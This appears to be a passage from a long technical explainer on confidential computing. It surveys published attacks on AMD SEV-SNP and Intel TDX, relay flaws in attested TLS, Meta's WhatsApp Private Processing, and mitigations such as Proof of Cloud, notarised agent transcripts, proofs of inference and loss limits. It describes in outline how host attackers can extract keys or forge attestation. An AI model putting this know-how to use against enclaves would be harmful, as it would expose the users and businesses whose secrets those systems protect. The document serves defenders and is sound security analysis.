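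StackWarp depends on simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run two threads at once. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a host on one thread could shift the stack pointer of a virtual machine on the other. A program uses this pointer to find its working data and to return to the right place after each subtask, so an attacker who moves it can cause exploitable errors. The researchers recovered a private RSA key, logged in over a network without the password, and gained administrator rights in two ways.

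Skyfall, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, reads data that a virtual machine leaves behind inside the processor. It builds on a group of AMD flaws disclosed in July 2025 and gets past some of the fixes for them. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine whose software they had changed to pause while the key was in the right place. They say a real attacker could instead use an existing technique to step through the program until the key appeared. According to their website, *SKYFALL*, the attack can also recover decrypted microcode and memory reserved for the machine's own firmware.

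### Why the published severity scores look low

AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates StackWarp's severity at 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 4.6 on a newer one. The rating counts no loss of confidentiality, although Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues used StackWarp to extract a private key. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the advisory on Fabricked, gives a score of 5.9 and also counts no loss of confidentiality, although Fabricked let researchers read protected memory.

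A flaw also scores lower on this scale if the attacker needs administrator rights. That makes sense for an ordinary server, where an administrator can already do almost anything, but customers pay for SEV-SNP because they don't want to trust the administrator. A seller that used these scores to decide which fixes to insist on would rank StackWarp near the bottom, even though the attack could expose the key that signs the orders.

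### Intel's record

All six attacks target AMD, but this is only weak evidence that Intel's TDX is safer. Five of the six come wholly or partly from ETH Zurich, so the count depends heavily on what a few researchers there chose to examine. Intel and AMD both check how the internal network is set up, but Fabricked found it infeasible to analyse Intel's mechanism, which is proprietary and undocumented. The paper examined AMD instead because the company had published documentation and source code.

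Staleus doesn't apply to Intel's TDX, because TDX isn't built around a separate security processor like AMD's. Intel also supplies signed software for particular motherboards, while AMD gives the motherboard maker's code more freedom. According to the *BreakFAST* website, nobody has fully studied whether Intel's internal networks have weaknesses like the one behind BreakFAST.

*HECKLER* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) showed that a malicious hypervisor could break into confidential virtual machines on both Intel TDX and AMD by sending them interrupts, the signals that tell a processor to stop and deal with something else. Kovacs reported that the researchers bypassed authentication and gained full administrator access on both. AMD placed the fault in the Linux kernel, and the researchers said Intel had reached the same conclusion. That kind of flaw is easier for a seller to deal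 with, because the kernel is part of the customer's own software and a suitable measurement can show whether it includes the fix.

Intel fixed other TDX flaws in February 2026, and more have appeared since. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD together published more than 50 advisories on one day in November, covering over 200 vulnerabilities. These included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and some fixes were still pending or unavailable. Intel fared worse in the physical attack DDRop, because De Meulemeester and colleagues used it to forge reports on TDX. A seller that accepted only Intel machines would avoid the six attacks in the table, but it would have little basis for assuming that TDX has fewer flaws.

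### From AMD to the server

Most of AMD's fixes, like Intel's, reach servers through their manufacturers' BIOS updates. MiTAC Computing, for example, publishes a list that matches AMD's bulletins to the BIOS versions for its products. The dates below are for ordinary server processors. Fixes for some of AMD's embedded chips, which go into specialised equipment, came later.

| Attack | First fix dated | Last server firmware dated or planned | Made public |
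|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | 30 June 2025 | 15 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 |
| Fabricked | 26 November 2025 | 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 |
| BreakFAST | 26 November 2025 | 15 December 2025 | 12 May 2026 |
| Skyfall | 12 August 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Mior | 12 August 2026 | December 2026 | November 2026 |

AMD handled Fabricked and BreakFAST fairly well. It learned of Fabricked in August 2025 and of BreakFAST on 26 September, and the first BreakFAST fix took two months. The researchers withheld their findings for several more months while manufacturers distributed the firmware. SGX.Fail found that the typical manufacturer had updates for half of its products within 52 days. At that pace, a manufacturer that received the last of the firmware on 15 December would have had updates for half of its products by early February, more than two months before Fabricked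 became public.

The researchers released the Mior paper and code before AMD had sent the platform firmware to server makers, which it planned to do in December. AMD had already listed firmware for the security processor in August, but it tells customers to get the BIOS update from their server maker. If manufacturers again take 52 days to release updates for half of their products, they will reach that point between late January and late February 2027.

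Even when a fix comes promptly, the host has to install it, and the host is the suspected attacker. Unlike a company protecting its own web server, a dishonest host has no reason to patch and can keep one server on old firmware for as long as it likes. AMD's fix protects the plywood seller only if the seller, or a verifier acting for it, rejects attestation reports from machines without the fix.

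### Telling a patched machine from an unpatched one

In many advisories, AMD gives the lowest firmware version that includes a fix, so the seller can reject reports that show a lower version. In an advisory on an older flaw that could let a host load malicious microcode, AMD says a virtual machine can use the report to confirm the fix is in place once the host has updated the BIOS and restarted.

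A seller has to check more than one of these numbers. AMD gives a minimum SEV-SNP firmware version for Fabricked and a minimum microcode version for StackWarp. In the May advisory that covers BreakFAST, AMD (2026) gave minimums for other parts of the firmware, which differ between Zen 4 and Zen 5. A verifier that checked only the microcode version could pass a machine that was still vulnerable to Fabricked.

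The minimum version numbers aren't always available when a seller needs them. AMD published its StackWarp advisory on 15 January 2026 but didn't add them until 27 February. The advisory lists none for the EPYC 8004 series, so a seller can't use version numbers to tell a patched machine in that series from an unpatched one. The seller could instead accept only virtual machines whose owners have ruled out simultaneous multithreading, a choice the attestation report also records. StackWarp needs that feature, but turning it off usually reduces how much work each server can do.

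The check also works only if an attacker can't forge the version numbers. In the Mior test, the researchers replaced the measurement, and the chip's security processor signed the result. AMD's chips derive their attestation keys partly from their firmware versions, which should make it hard for an unpatched chip to sign as a patched one. But AMD warns that one of the two BreakFAST flaws, which it scores at 8.5, could let an attacker run code inside the security processor. That attacker might be able to forge the version numbers as well as the measurement.

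### What happened before the patch

A report shows which firmware the machine has when the chip signs the report, not which firmware it had in the months before. Suppose the plywood agent started on a rented EPYC 9135 in June 2025, and the cloud company installed the fixes for Fabricked and BreakFAST in January 2026. A wholesaler that asks for a report in February will see that the machine is patched, but not whether somebody used one of those flaws to copy the agent's private key the previous autumn. If the agent has kept that key, the thief can sign orders with it, and the new report makes those orders look more trustworthy than they are.

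The seller can address this by accepting only a key that the agent created after the update and that is tied to a new report. A new key does not protect earlier orders or secrets the host has already read, such as the highest price the furniture maker would pay.

The January update didn't stop Mior either. Mior worked on firmware from both before and after the Fabricked fix, and AMD's first fix for Mior is dated 12 August 2026. The EPYC 9135 went on sale on 10 October 2024. If the flaw Mior exploits was there from the start, no set of updates would have protected the processor against every attack in the table during its first 22 months. The researchers may well have been the first to find these flaws.

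The flaws still cause problems for anyone who relies on an old report. If the furniture maker's agent ordered the panel saw on 3 March 2026 from a fully updated AMD server, the dealer's report would have met every minimum AMD had published by then. By November, the furniture maker could show an arbitrator a published method that would have let someone forge that report.

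## Valid reports from the wrong machine

A genuine attestation report, signed with a key that nobody has stolen, can still mislead a relying party if it comes from a different computer than the one that party is connected to. In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that common ways of combining attestation with an encrypted connection don't prevent a client from checking one machine and sending its data to another.

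Suppose the wholesaler's sales agent also runs in an enclave, and the plywood agent will share the furniture maker's payment details only with the sales agent's published code. If a stranger's computer can present the sales agent's report as its own, the stranger gets the payment details.

### Which server, and which connection

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides exchange one-off public values and use them to calculate the same secret. The server also proves its identity with a certificate. The two sides then derive the keys that encrypt their data.

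An ordinary certificate can show that a server belongs to the wholesaler, but not what software it runs. Attested TLS adds an attestation report that identifies the software. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that Intel's version and a draft internet standard sent the report instead of the certificate, so the client learned what software the server ran but not whose server it was. An attacker could divert the connection to another machine running the same software, perhaps one in the attacker's own office.

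Relaying is a separate problem, in which one machine produces the report and another presents it. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, define the missing property roughly like this:

If the client accepts report e on a connection with secret x, and the enclave issued e for a connection with secret y, then x = y.

They test this for three secrets: the one both sides calculate first, the key that encrypts part of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the client's data after the handshake. The test of the last key is the strongest, and it is the one that matters for the payment details.

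Developers try to link a report to a connection by putting a value in the field that software can fill in. The researchers tested seven choices:

| Value in the report | Systems that used it |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's TLS handshake | Meta's Private Processing, before an update |
| Separate random number for attestation | None named |
| "Early exporter", calculated from the client's first message | None named |
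| Server's public key | None named |
| Attestation number and early exporter | None named |
| Attestation number and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design |
| Attestation number, public key and early exporter | An earlier draft standard |

None of the seven prevented relaying. A machine in the middle can pass on the client's random numbers, and the early exporter doesn't depend on anything the server contributes. A public key helps only while the matching private key stays secret. In all seven, the server sends the report during the handshake, before the key that encrypts the client's data exists, so the report can't include anything derived from that key.

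The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for ways to violate a stated property. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, notes that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without using such methods and hadn't found the problem.

### What the attacker must already control

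The attacker has to control a point between the client and the server, as a host normally does. That may be enough if the report contains only random numbers, but if it also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key too. According to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, someone could extract that key through physical access to the server or attacks that leak data from the processor.

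Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) add in an individual Internet-Draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, that poor random numbers could make a key predictable. They cite a flaw that could cause AMD's Zen 5 processors to return insufficiently random values while reporting success, but they don't claim that it compromised any attested TLS product.

A key stolen from an enclave can remain useful after the attack ends. During the attack, the key often gives the attacker little extra, because they may be able to read the customer's data directly. But if the enclave keeps using the same key, the attacker can go on impersonating it without breaking in again. A report that covers the connection's own secret would prevent this.

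The draft compares the flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with Fabricked's 5.9, and calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. I don't find the comparison convincing, because against designs that include a public key, an attacker must first get the private key, and attacks like Fabricked can make that possible.

### Advisories and fixes

The official record for CVE-2026-33697 covers only Cocos AI, a platform for running AI on confidential data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), which summarises a report in The Register, also links the CVE number to Meta's system and Contrast. The researchers say both have the same weakness.

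The draft gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | The researchers report the flaw to Cocos AI's developers |
| 27 February 2026 | The developers acknowledge it publicly |
| 26 March 2026 | The CVE record appears |
| 22 July 2026 | The Consortium's vulnerable prototype moves to an archive |
| 23 July 2026 | The draft standard's authors withdraw it |
| 29 July 2026 | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory on relay attacks |
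| 4 September 2026 | Privasys, another developer, moves two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake |

Cocos AI had no patch when the CVE record appeared. The record recommended three partial mitigations: current firmware, stricter checks of the report and, where possible, ordinary certificates on both sides. In *TLS and TEEs*, the developers describe the researchers' findings and the limits of their own design.

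The draft's timeline includes no advisory from Meta. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered both Meta's system and Contrast vulnerable.

They also count 14 published security notices, which overstates the number of separate flaws. Three entries describe the same Cocos AI problem. Another, rated critical, concerns Contrast's failure to detect some substituted software images, which has little to do with linking a report to a connection. Two later Cocos AI notices are more relevant. According to one, the software could accept an AMD report whose linking field was empty. Even a well-designed protocol fails if the software doesn't check that field.

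### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake. By then, both sides can calculate a value called an exporter from the connection's secrets. In simplified form, the report would contain:

Hash(client's random number ‖ exporter value)

The client calculates the exporter value itself and compares the results. A machine in the middle would have one connection to the client and another to the enclave, with different secrets, so the values wouldn't match. The client should send nothing sensitive until this check succeeds. It can also request another report later without reconnecting, which would suit a purchasing agent that stays connected all day and occasionally places a large order.

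*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes TLSLatch, a defence that works with existing applications. It attests that the server's one-off public value came from inside the enclave and holds back outgoing traffic until verification succeeds.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) fairly objects to some of the headlines, arguing that the researchers broke a way of using attestation, not the hardware or attestation itself. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells enclave software and recommends verifying an enclave first, giving it a shared secret, and using that secret to set up the connection. An impostor without the secret can't complete the connection. But whoever releases the secret still has to encrypt it to a key that only the verified enclave holds. If that key leaks, or the attestation report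 is forged, the impostor gets the secret too.

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is developing a standard for attested connections. SC Media reports that the group is incorporating formal verification, the kind of mathematical checking that found the relay problem. Participants disagree about when to attest. One proposal keeps the report in the handshake, adds a different linking value and allows further reports later. Sardar and colleagues object that the new value still includes no shared secret and that the later reports make the early one unnecessary.

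Sardar has a stake in this argument as an author of the rival proposal, which attests only after the handshake. In a 2026 talk, Sardar said the proposal was still undergoing formal analysis. The reason for waiting until the connection's keys exist seems sound to me, but a complete protocol built this way could still be insecure.

### What WhatsApp users were promised

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the participants' devices hold the keys. Some AI features need more computing power than a phone has, so the phone must send messages to a server. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) promises that sharing messages with its system "does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else". Meta hosts the servers, so the enclaves have to protect the messages from Meta itself.

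The system uses AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 graphics processors. The user's phone connects through an outside relay, currently run by Fastly, which hides its internet address from Meta. An enclave creates a new key pair for the connection and returns an attestation report. The phone checks the report and compares the software's measurements with a log kept by Cloudflare, so Meta can't quietly substitute unpublished code.

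Outside reviews led to improvements in WhatsApp's Private Inference. Before one review, its attestation reports included no timestamp or random value from the client, so someone who had compromised an enclave once could have reused its report and keys indefinitely, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The phone now supplies a random number for each connection, which stops an attacker from using old reports.

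That doesn't stop an attacker from relaying a new report. In the October 2026 version of its white paper, Meta still links the report to the random number and the public key, not to a secret from the finished connection. The enclave makes the flaw much harder to exploit by using a new key for each connection, so a key stolen from an earlier connection won't work on a later one. An outsider would also have to get past another layer of encryption. But users were promised protection from Meta as well, and Meta controls both the key to that layer and the machines.

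Meta has also added a list of authorised host identities that researchers can audit. This should make it harder to divert users to a machine outside Meta's data centres, though it can't rule out tampering with a machine on the list.

### The case against calling it equivalent

In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue that enclaves don't resolve this conflict. They contrast enclaves with end-to-end encryption, which helps provide "mathematical guarantees" that the company running a messaging service can't read its users' messages. They are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the user's device.

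The relay flaw supports their argument. With end-to-end encryption, Meta's servers never handle a readable message. Private Processing puts readable messages in an enclave on Meta's premises, and the user depends on the chips, the software and the attested connection to keep Meta from seeing them. Meta acknowledges that the technology needs "different security guarantees", and its threat model excludes collusion with its hardware vendors.

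Some information also leaves the enclave by design. If a question needs current information, the model can write up to five web searches of up to 100 characters each, based on the user's request and the conversation. The enclave sends them unencrypted to Meta's other systems, which pass them to a search company without the user's identity. Users can see these searches and turn the feature off.

The builders' best argument is that the usual alternative is an ordinary server, where the provider can read everything. Meta says it designed the system for tasks that neither end-to-end encryption nor the phone can handle. The blog Unmitigated Risk, which goes on to discuss problems with enclaves, praises Apple's Private Cloud Compute on similar grounds. Apple publishes every production build to a log, and its devices won't communicate with servers whose measurements don't match the log.

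I think each side is right about the comparison it makes. Private Processing is a real improvement on an ordinary AI server, but a WhatsApp user who turns it on gives up some of the protection the messages had before.

### When two agents check each other

Before the plywood agent shares its payment details, it needs to connect the sales agent's report to four things:

- **This connection.** The report should include a new random number and a value derived from the connection's secret.
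- **This key.** If the sales agent will sign its quotes, the report should also cover the public key that verifies those signatures.
- **This machine.** The report should match an identifier that the cloud provider has assigned to the machine, so that an attacker can't divert the connection to another machine running the same code.
- **This company.** An ordinary certificate should still show that the agent belongs to the wholesaler.

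An IETF draft on uses for SEAT's work similarly says that attestation should be linked to both the connection and the machine, and that it should supplement ordinary authentication rather than replace it. The machine is the hardest part for strangers to check, because the plywood agent has to learn from somebody it trusts which identifiers are legitimate, and a cloud company may move the sales agent to a different server next week.

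The sales agent has to make the same checks in the other direction. The researchers' published model covers only servers that prove themselves to clients, and they make no claims about other arrangements. Two agents checking each other would need a protocol whose analysis covers both reports on the same connection.

Until such a protocol exists, the agents can limit the damage by signing their messages, so that a machine in the middle can't change an order's terms. Signing doesn't protect payment details or the highest price the furniture maker will pay, because a thief only needs to read them. The plywood agent should send that information only if it can verify the connection.

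## Repairs that do not rest on the chip alone

The plywood agent needs a trustworthy list of the machines that belong to a real cloud company, so that it doesn't send payment details to the wrong machine. Sellers need the same information about buyers' machines, because TEE.fail let researchers forge Intel reports on any computer. Several projects now supply this information. Other repairs use evidence that doesn't come from an enclave, or limit how much anyone loses when a chip fails.

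### Lists of machines in known data centres

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) defines Proof of Cloud as cryptographic proof that an enclave runs on hardware in a known provider's facility. Google already offers a simple version for Intel TDX. Every Intel server has an identifier, which appears in the certificate behind its attestation reports. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, anyone can look up that identifier in a public registry. If the machine belongs to Google, the registry returns its location and the date when Google last provisioned its certificates. Google also adds a hash to the report to identify the customer's virtual machine.

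Suppose the furniture maker extracts the key from a server in its back office and forges a report. The report comes with that server's certificate, whose identifier isn't in Google's registry, so the wholesaler can reject it. But if an insider extracted a key from one of Google's servers, reports forged with that key would pass this check.

Intel has designed a more general scheme, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, which any hosting company could use. The hosting company signs a statement that it owns the machine with a certain identifier, and the seller compares that identifier with the one in the attestation report. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, which cancels the old statement. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel hadn't yet released the tools for this and that nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

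A third version depends on inspections. On the day TEE.fail became public, Secret Labs, the company behind Secret Network, announced the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a consortium with Phala, Near, Oasis, Nillion and others whose members would check where one another's servers are. zkVerify (2025), which joined later, describes a shared public registry that links hardware identities to verified locations. When *Physical integrity* appeared, only the first of three planned levels was working. At that level, people have to confirm for every processor that a provider controls the machine, which is slow, and the public couldn't yet search the registry. The alliance also governs the registry, so companies that sell enclave services decide which machines count as safe.

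All of these lists can go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest data centre could let a listed machine leave the building without resetting it. The machine would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or someone updated the list.

A list of owners also doesn't show what software the host runs beneath the enclave. Flashbots' Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) addresses this by combining a report from the confidential virtual machine with one from a TPM. The virtual machine's report contains a hash of the TPM's key, which ties the two together. When a customer rents a whole server, the TPM will sign only if the host started with approved software. A time limit on replies makes it harder to forward requests to a TPM in another building. DCEA can therefore expose a modified hypervisor, which Intel's scheme can't. However, it requires the cloud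 company to give customers access to TPM functions that many providers don't offer. Flashbots has built a prototype on Google's cloud.

### Amazon's word

With Nitro Enclaves, the relying party trusts Amazon from the start. According to AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*, the root of trust for NitroTPM, a related product, is Amazon's own system, and Amazon's certificate authority vouches for the documents. Nitro Enclaves work the same way. *Physical integrity* says that Nitro doesn't encrypt memory and wouldn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access, but calls it the cleanest model of the three big clouds for anyone who accepts having to trust the operator. The wholesaler checks one chain of signatures, which covers both the software and the company that runs it. A key stolen from an Intel server can't be used to forge a Nitro report.

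Wilson (2026), an Amazon vice president, said in the conference talk *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". Wilson also said that no mechanism lets staff log in to the host machines or read customers' memory, and that Amazon's service terms restrict such access. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. In 2026, Amazon added an isolation component backed by 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that one virtual machine can't read or alter another's data without authorisation.

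That proof is strong evidence about the code, and better than anything Intel or AMD has published about a whole server. It doesn't show that Amazon is running the proven code on a particular machine. The wholesaler can rely only on Amazon's signature, contracts and reputation for that.

### Does this bring back trust in the operator?

Proof of Cloud still requires trust in the cloud provider, as its designers mostly admit. *Mind the Gap*, a longer Flashbots article by the same two researchers, says that Proof of Cloud "is not about removing trust in cloud providers". Its purpose is to name the provider that customers were already relying on to prevent physical attacks. In the discussion below *Physical integrity*, a reader asked whether the conclusion was simply to trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that these companies' data centres close the gap that physical attacks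 opened, but conceded that a government could still compel a provider to help.

Enclaves were supposed to protect the furniture maker from its cloud company and the wholesaler from the furniture maker. Proof of Cloud gives up part of the first protection to restore the second. I think this is a good trade for a plywood order, because Google has very little to gain from helping a furniture maker cheat its supplier, but a bad one for a user who wants to hide messages from the company that runs the servers.

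DCEA doesn't require complete trust in the cloud company, because its threat model still treats the host's software as hostile. In practice, operators often trust the cloud company more than that. In response to a software attack on TDX, Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* says that Flashbots runs its deployments on cloud providers it trusts not to do anything malicious in the hypervisor. Under that assumption, an enclave can still keep out intruders, but it no longer gives the wholesaler much evidence that is independent of the cloud company.

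### What operators changed after the 2025 attacks

Phala's responses to two attacks show how quickly a change of chip can become outdated. On 30 September 2025, after WireTap, Phala (2025) announced that it was shutting down its SGX machines and moving to NVIDIA's technology and TDX, which it described as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". Four weeks later, TEE.fail broke TDX through the memory bus. That day, Phala (2025) told customers that they didn't need to do anything, because its servers were in guarded data centres with "no feasible path" for the attack. It was now relying on the data centres' physical security and a list of approved hardware rather than on the chip's resistance.

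Phala has since added support for more than one kind of attestation. Its key service can check TDX reports from Google's cloud and Nitro reports from Amazon's before it releases keys, according to *Attestation Integration*.

Flashbots added Google's registry check to its verification software, so users can tell whether one of its services runs in a Google data centre or, as Flashbots puts it, "potentially someone's basement". Flashbots would prefer Intel's scheme because other hosting companies could use it too.

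Secret Network lets machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without manual approval because Microsoft signs evidence that they run there. Other machines must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote. *Physical integrity* found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had controls like these or added them, and none said it would continue to admit anyone with only a valid report.

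### An identity document and a notary

A seller who doesn't want to rely on a chip or a cloud company can get some evidence from the agent's internet connections. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), a system meant to authenticate an agent's outputs even when the host is dishonest.

Each agent has an Agent Identity Document, which lists its model and tools and how to check the output of each. The plywood agent's document might list an OpenAI model, a price service, and the public key of a notary who can confirm what OpenAI's server sent. The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document, so it changes if the furniture maker switches to another model. An agent in Drake's registry keeps its identifier and its good record after such a switch.

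For services such as OpenAI's, Grigor and colleagues use notarised web connections, which they call Web Proofs. In outline:

1. The host and the notary jointly open an encrypted connection to OpenAI. Neither can complete it alone, and only the host can read what passes through it.

2. When the exchange is over, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, which prevents the host from changing it later.

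3. The host shows the wholesaler the relevant parts and hides others, such as its API key.

4. The wholesaler checks the notary's signature and OpenAI's certificate. It also checks that the request and the answer fit the rules in the identity document.

The faster alternative is an enclave proxy, which forwards the request and signs a record of it without requiring any changes from OpenAI. The proxy has to read the data, so a host that breaks the enclave could steal the API key.

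Grigor and colleagues timed both methods. The figures are average seconds per message.

| Model | Direct | Enclave proxy | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 5.9 |

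The reported slowdown of typically less than threefold holds for first messages, but by the 32nd message four of the five models took more than three times as long as a direct call. Each request repeats the conversation so far, so the notary has more to process. Summarising old messages would help. For an agent that places a few orders a day, even nine seconds hardly matters.

They also built a trading agent that used notarised connections for its decisions and an enclave proxy for public market prices. A notarised decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 through the proxy.

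### What the notary can't confirm

A dishonest notary could help the furniture maker forge a transcript, so the wholesaler has to choose a notary that the furniture maker doesn't control. Several organisations could share the role. The notary could also run in an enclave, which added about 12% to the total time in a test with TDX. An attacker who broke that enclave might get the notary's signing key, but not the text of the conversation, which the notary doesn't have.

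As in the guardrail trials, the wholesaler learns which company answered, but has to trust that company about which model it used. And if the furniture maker hides the agent's instructions, the wholesaler can't tell whether they include a spending limit.

VET doesn't ensure that a proof is recent. The wholesaler could address this by putting a new random number in each quote and requiring the transcript to include it. It would be harder to stop the furniture maker from asking the model the same question twenty times and submitting only the answer it likes best, because all twenty transcripts would be genuine. For this reason, Grigor and colleagues claim only to authenticate an agent's outputs, and leave full independence from the host as a goal.

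### Proving the model's arithmetic

A cryptographic proof of inference can show that a particular model produced an answer, without requiring trust in a chip, a notary or the company running the model. In 2025, Grigor and colleagues considered such proofs too computationally demanding to be practical for large language models, citing a time of about 15 seconds per output for a network with only 61,000 parameters.

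Costs have fallen a lot since then. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every step of a model with 32 billion parameters. Proving 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor and costs about 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 MiB, and a verifier can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core. Making the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. That would be far too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but the added cost is negligible on a £5,000 order.

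The bigger difficulty is that the proof covers a slightly different model. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and how the software groups requests. Solberg replaces this with exact integer arithmetic. In a test on Wikipedia text, the integer version chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Useful performance suffered less, and the integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests. A furniture maker that wanted these proofs would have to run the integer version for its orders.

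Sable also doesn't hide the calculation. Its verifier has the prompt, and about 20,000 proofs could reveal the weights of a secret model. Solberg therefore recommends it for public models and for auditors. FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the weights and works on a model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. By default, however, it checks only one token for each stretch of up to 1,024, and it doesn't check the random choices most chatbots make between possible words.

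Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the substitute model. The provider runs its normal software, records the intermediate results, and then proves a random sample of them to within a permitted rounding error. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the proof samples k pieces, then:

chance of catching the cheat = 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If half the work were wrong, checking 20 samples would miss the cheating about once in a million attempts. Song uses far more samples, because a provider could retry privately until the samples missed the errors. But under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass. Stricter settings require more computation. Proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

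Faster checks verify less of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along a path through the network. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds. An older system that proves the whole calculation took 388 seconds.

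### Running the model again

The simplest check is for someone else to run the same model on the same input. *TOPLOC* makes this easier by storing a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker can use different hardware, and comparing fingerprints is much faster than generating the original answer. In tests, the method detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms.

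The checker needs the model's weights and the full prompt. Song adds that reproducing the original random choices also requires the random seed, and that a customer of a closed model has none of these. For an open model, the wholesaler and the furniture maker could appoint an auditor who is allowed to see the highest price the furniture maker will pay. The auditor could rerun one order in fifty, or only the disputed ones.

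Proofs and re-execution can show that a calculation was correct, but unlike an enclave, they don't keep a secret from the host. The furniture maker's server still holds the key that signs orders, and any wallet key on it could still be copied. A seller that cares which model wrote an order may not need an enclave, but one that relies on money locked in the agent's wallet still does, unless a smart contract holds the money.

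### How much can one stolen key cost?

Suppose a company runs purchasing agents for 200 furniture makers on one Intel server, so the same attestation key signs the reports for all of them. Each agent may order up to £5,000 of goods a day on credit. A thief copies the key and poses as all 200 agents, which works because sellers accept any new signing key that comes with a valid report. Nobody notices until the first invoices fall due after 30 days. Intel and the sellers then need three days to revoke the key and update their software.

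Maximum loss = agents × daily limit × days until revocation takes effect

= 200 × £5,000 × 33 = £33 million

The table shows how other arrangements would change this.

| Arrangement | Most that sellers could lose |
|---|---|
| £5,000 a day per agent, key revoked after 33 days | £33 million |
| £5,000 a day per agent, key revoked after 3 days | £3 million |
| £5,000 of unpaid orders per agent at any time | £1 million |
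| £5,000 of unpaid orders per agent, 4 agents per key | £20,000 |

A limit on unpaid orders works much better than a daily limit, because the thief never pays and so the limit never resets. It then no longer matters how long revocation takes. But somebody has to keep a running total across all sellers, or the thief can use up the full limit with each of them. Sellers would also have to count the agents each key vouches for, since a thief could otherwise invent more agents.

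In the earlier example, attacking a guarded server cost a technician an expected £23,150, far more than one agent's £5,000. The same attack on the shared server would give the thief access to £1 million. Even if the thief could resell the plywood for only a tenth of its value, the attack would bring in £100,000. A seller that compares the cost of the attack with its own £5,000 order will therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe, because the attacker compares that cost with the value of everything the key can unlock.

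With four agents per key, the total falls below the technician's cost, though the company would need 50 servers instead of one. This still doesn't help if the furniture maker owns the server, because its cost was £3,150, less than the limit for a single agent. The wholesaler would have to lower the limit or insist on a machine in a listed data centre.

### Several chips, shorter-lived keys and deposits

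Requiring matching reports from an Intel machine and an AMD machine makes forgery harder. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, for example, the chance of both failing would be 1%. But the failures may not be independent, because one skilled attacker could buy both kinds of server. A wallet key copied to both machines would also be easier to steal, like Secret Network's shared seed. Splitting the key so that no machine ever holds all of it avoids this problem but slows signing and adds network traffic.

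Short-lived keys limit what a thief can do with one stolen copy. Oasis, a blockchain network, changes its transaction encryption keys every epoch (a fixed period) and erases the old ones, so a later break shouldn't expose earlier transactions. Short-lived keys help less if the thief has the attestation key, because they can get a new signing key accepted whenever the last one expires.

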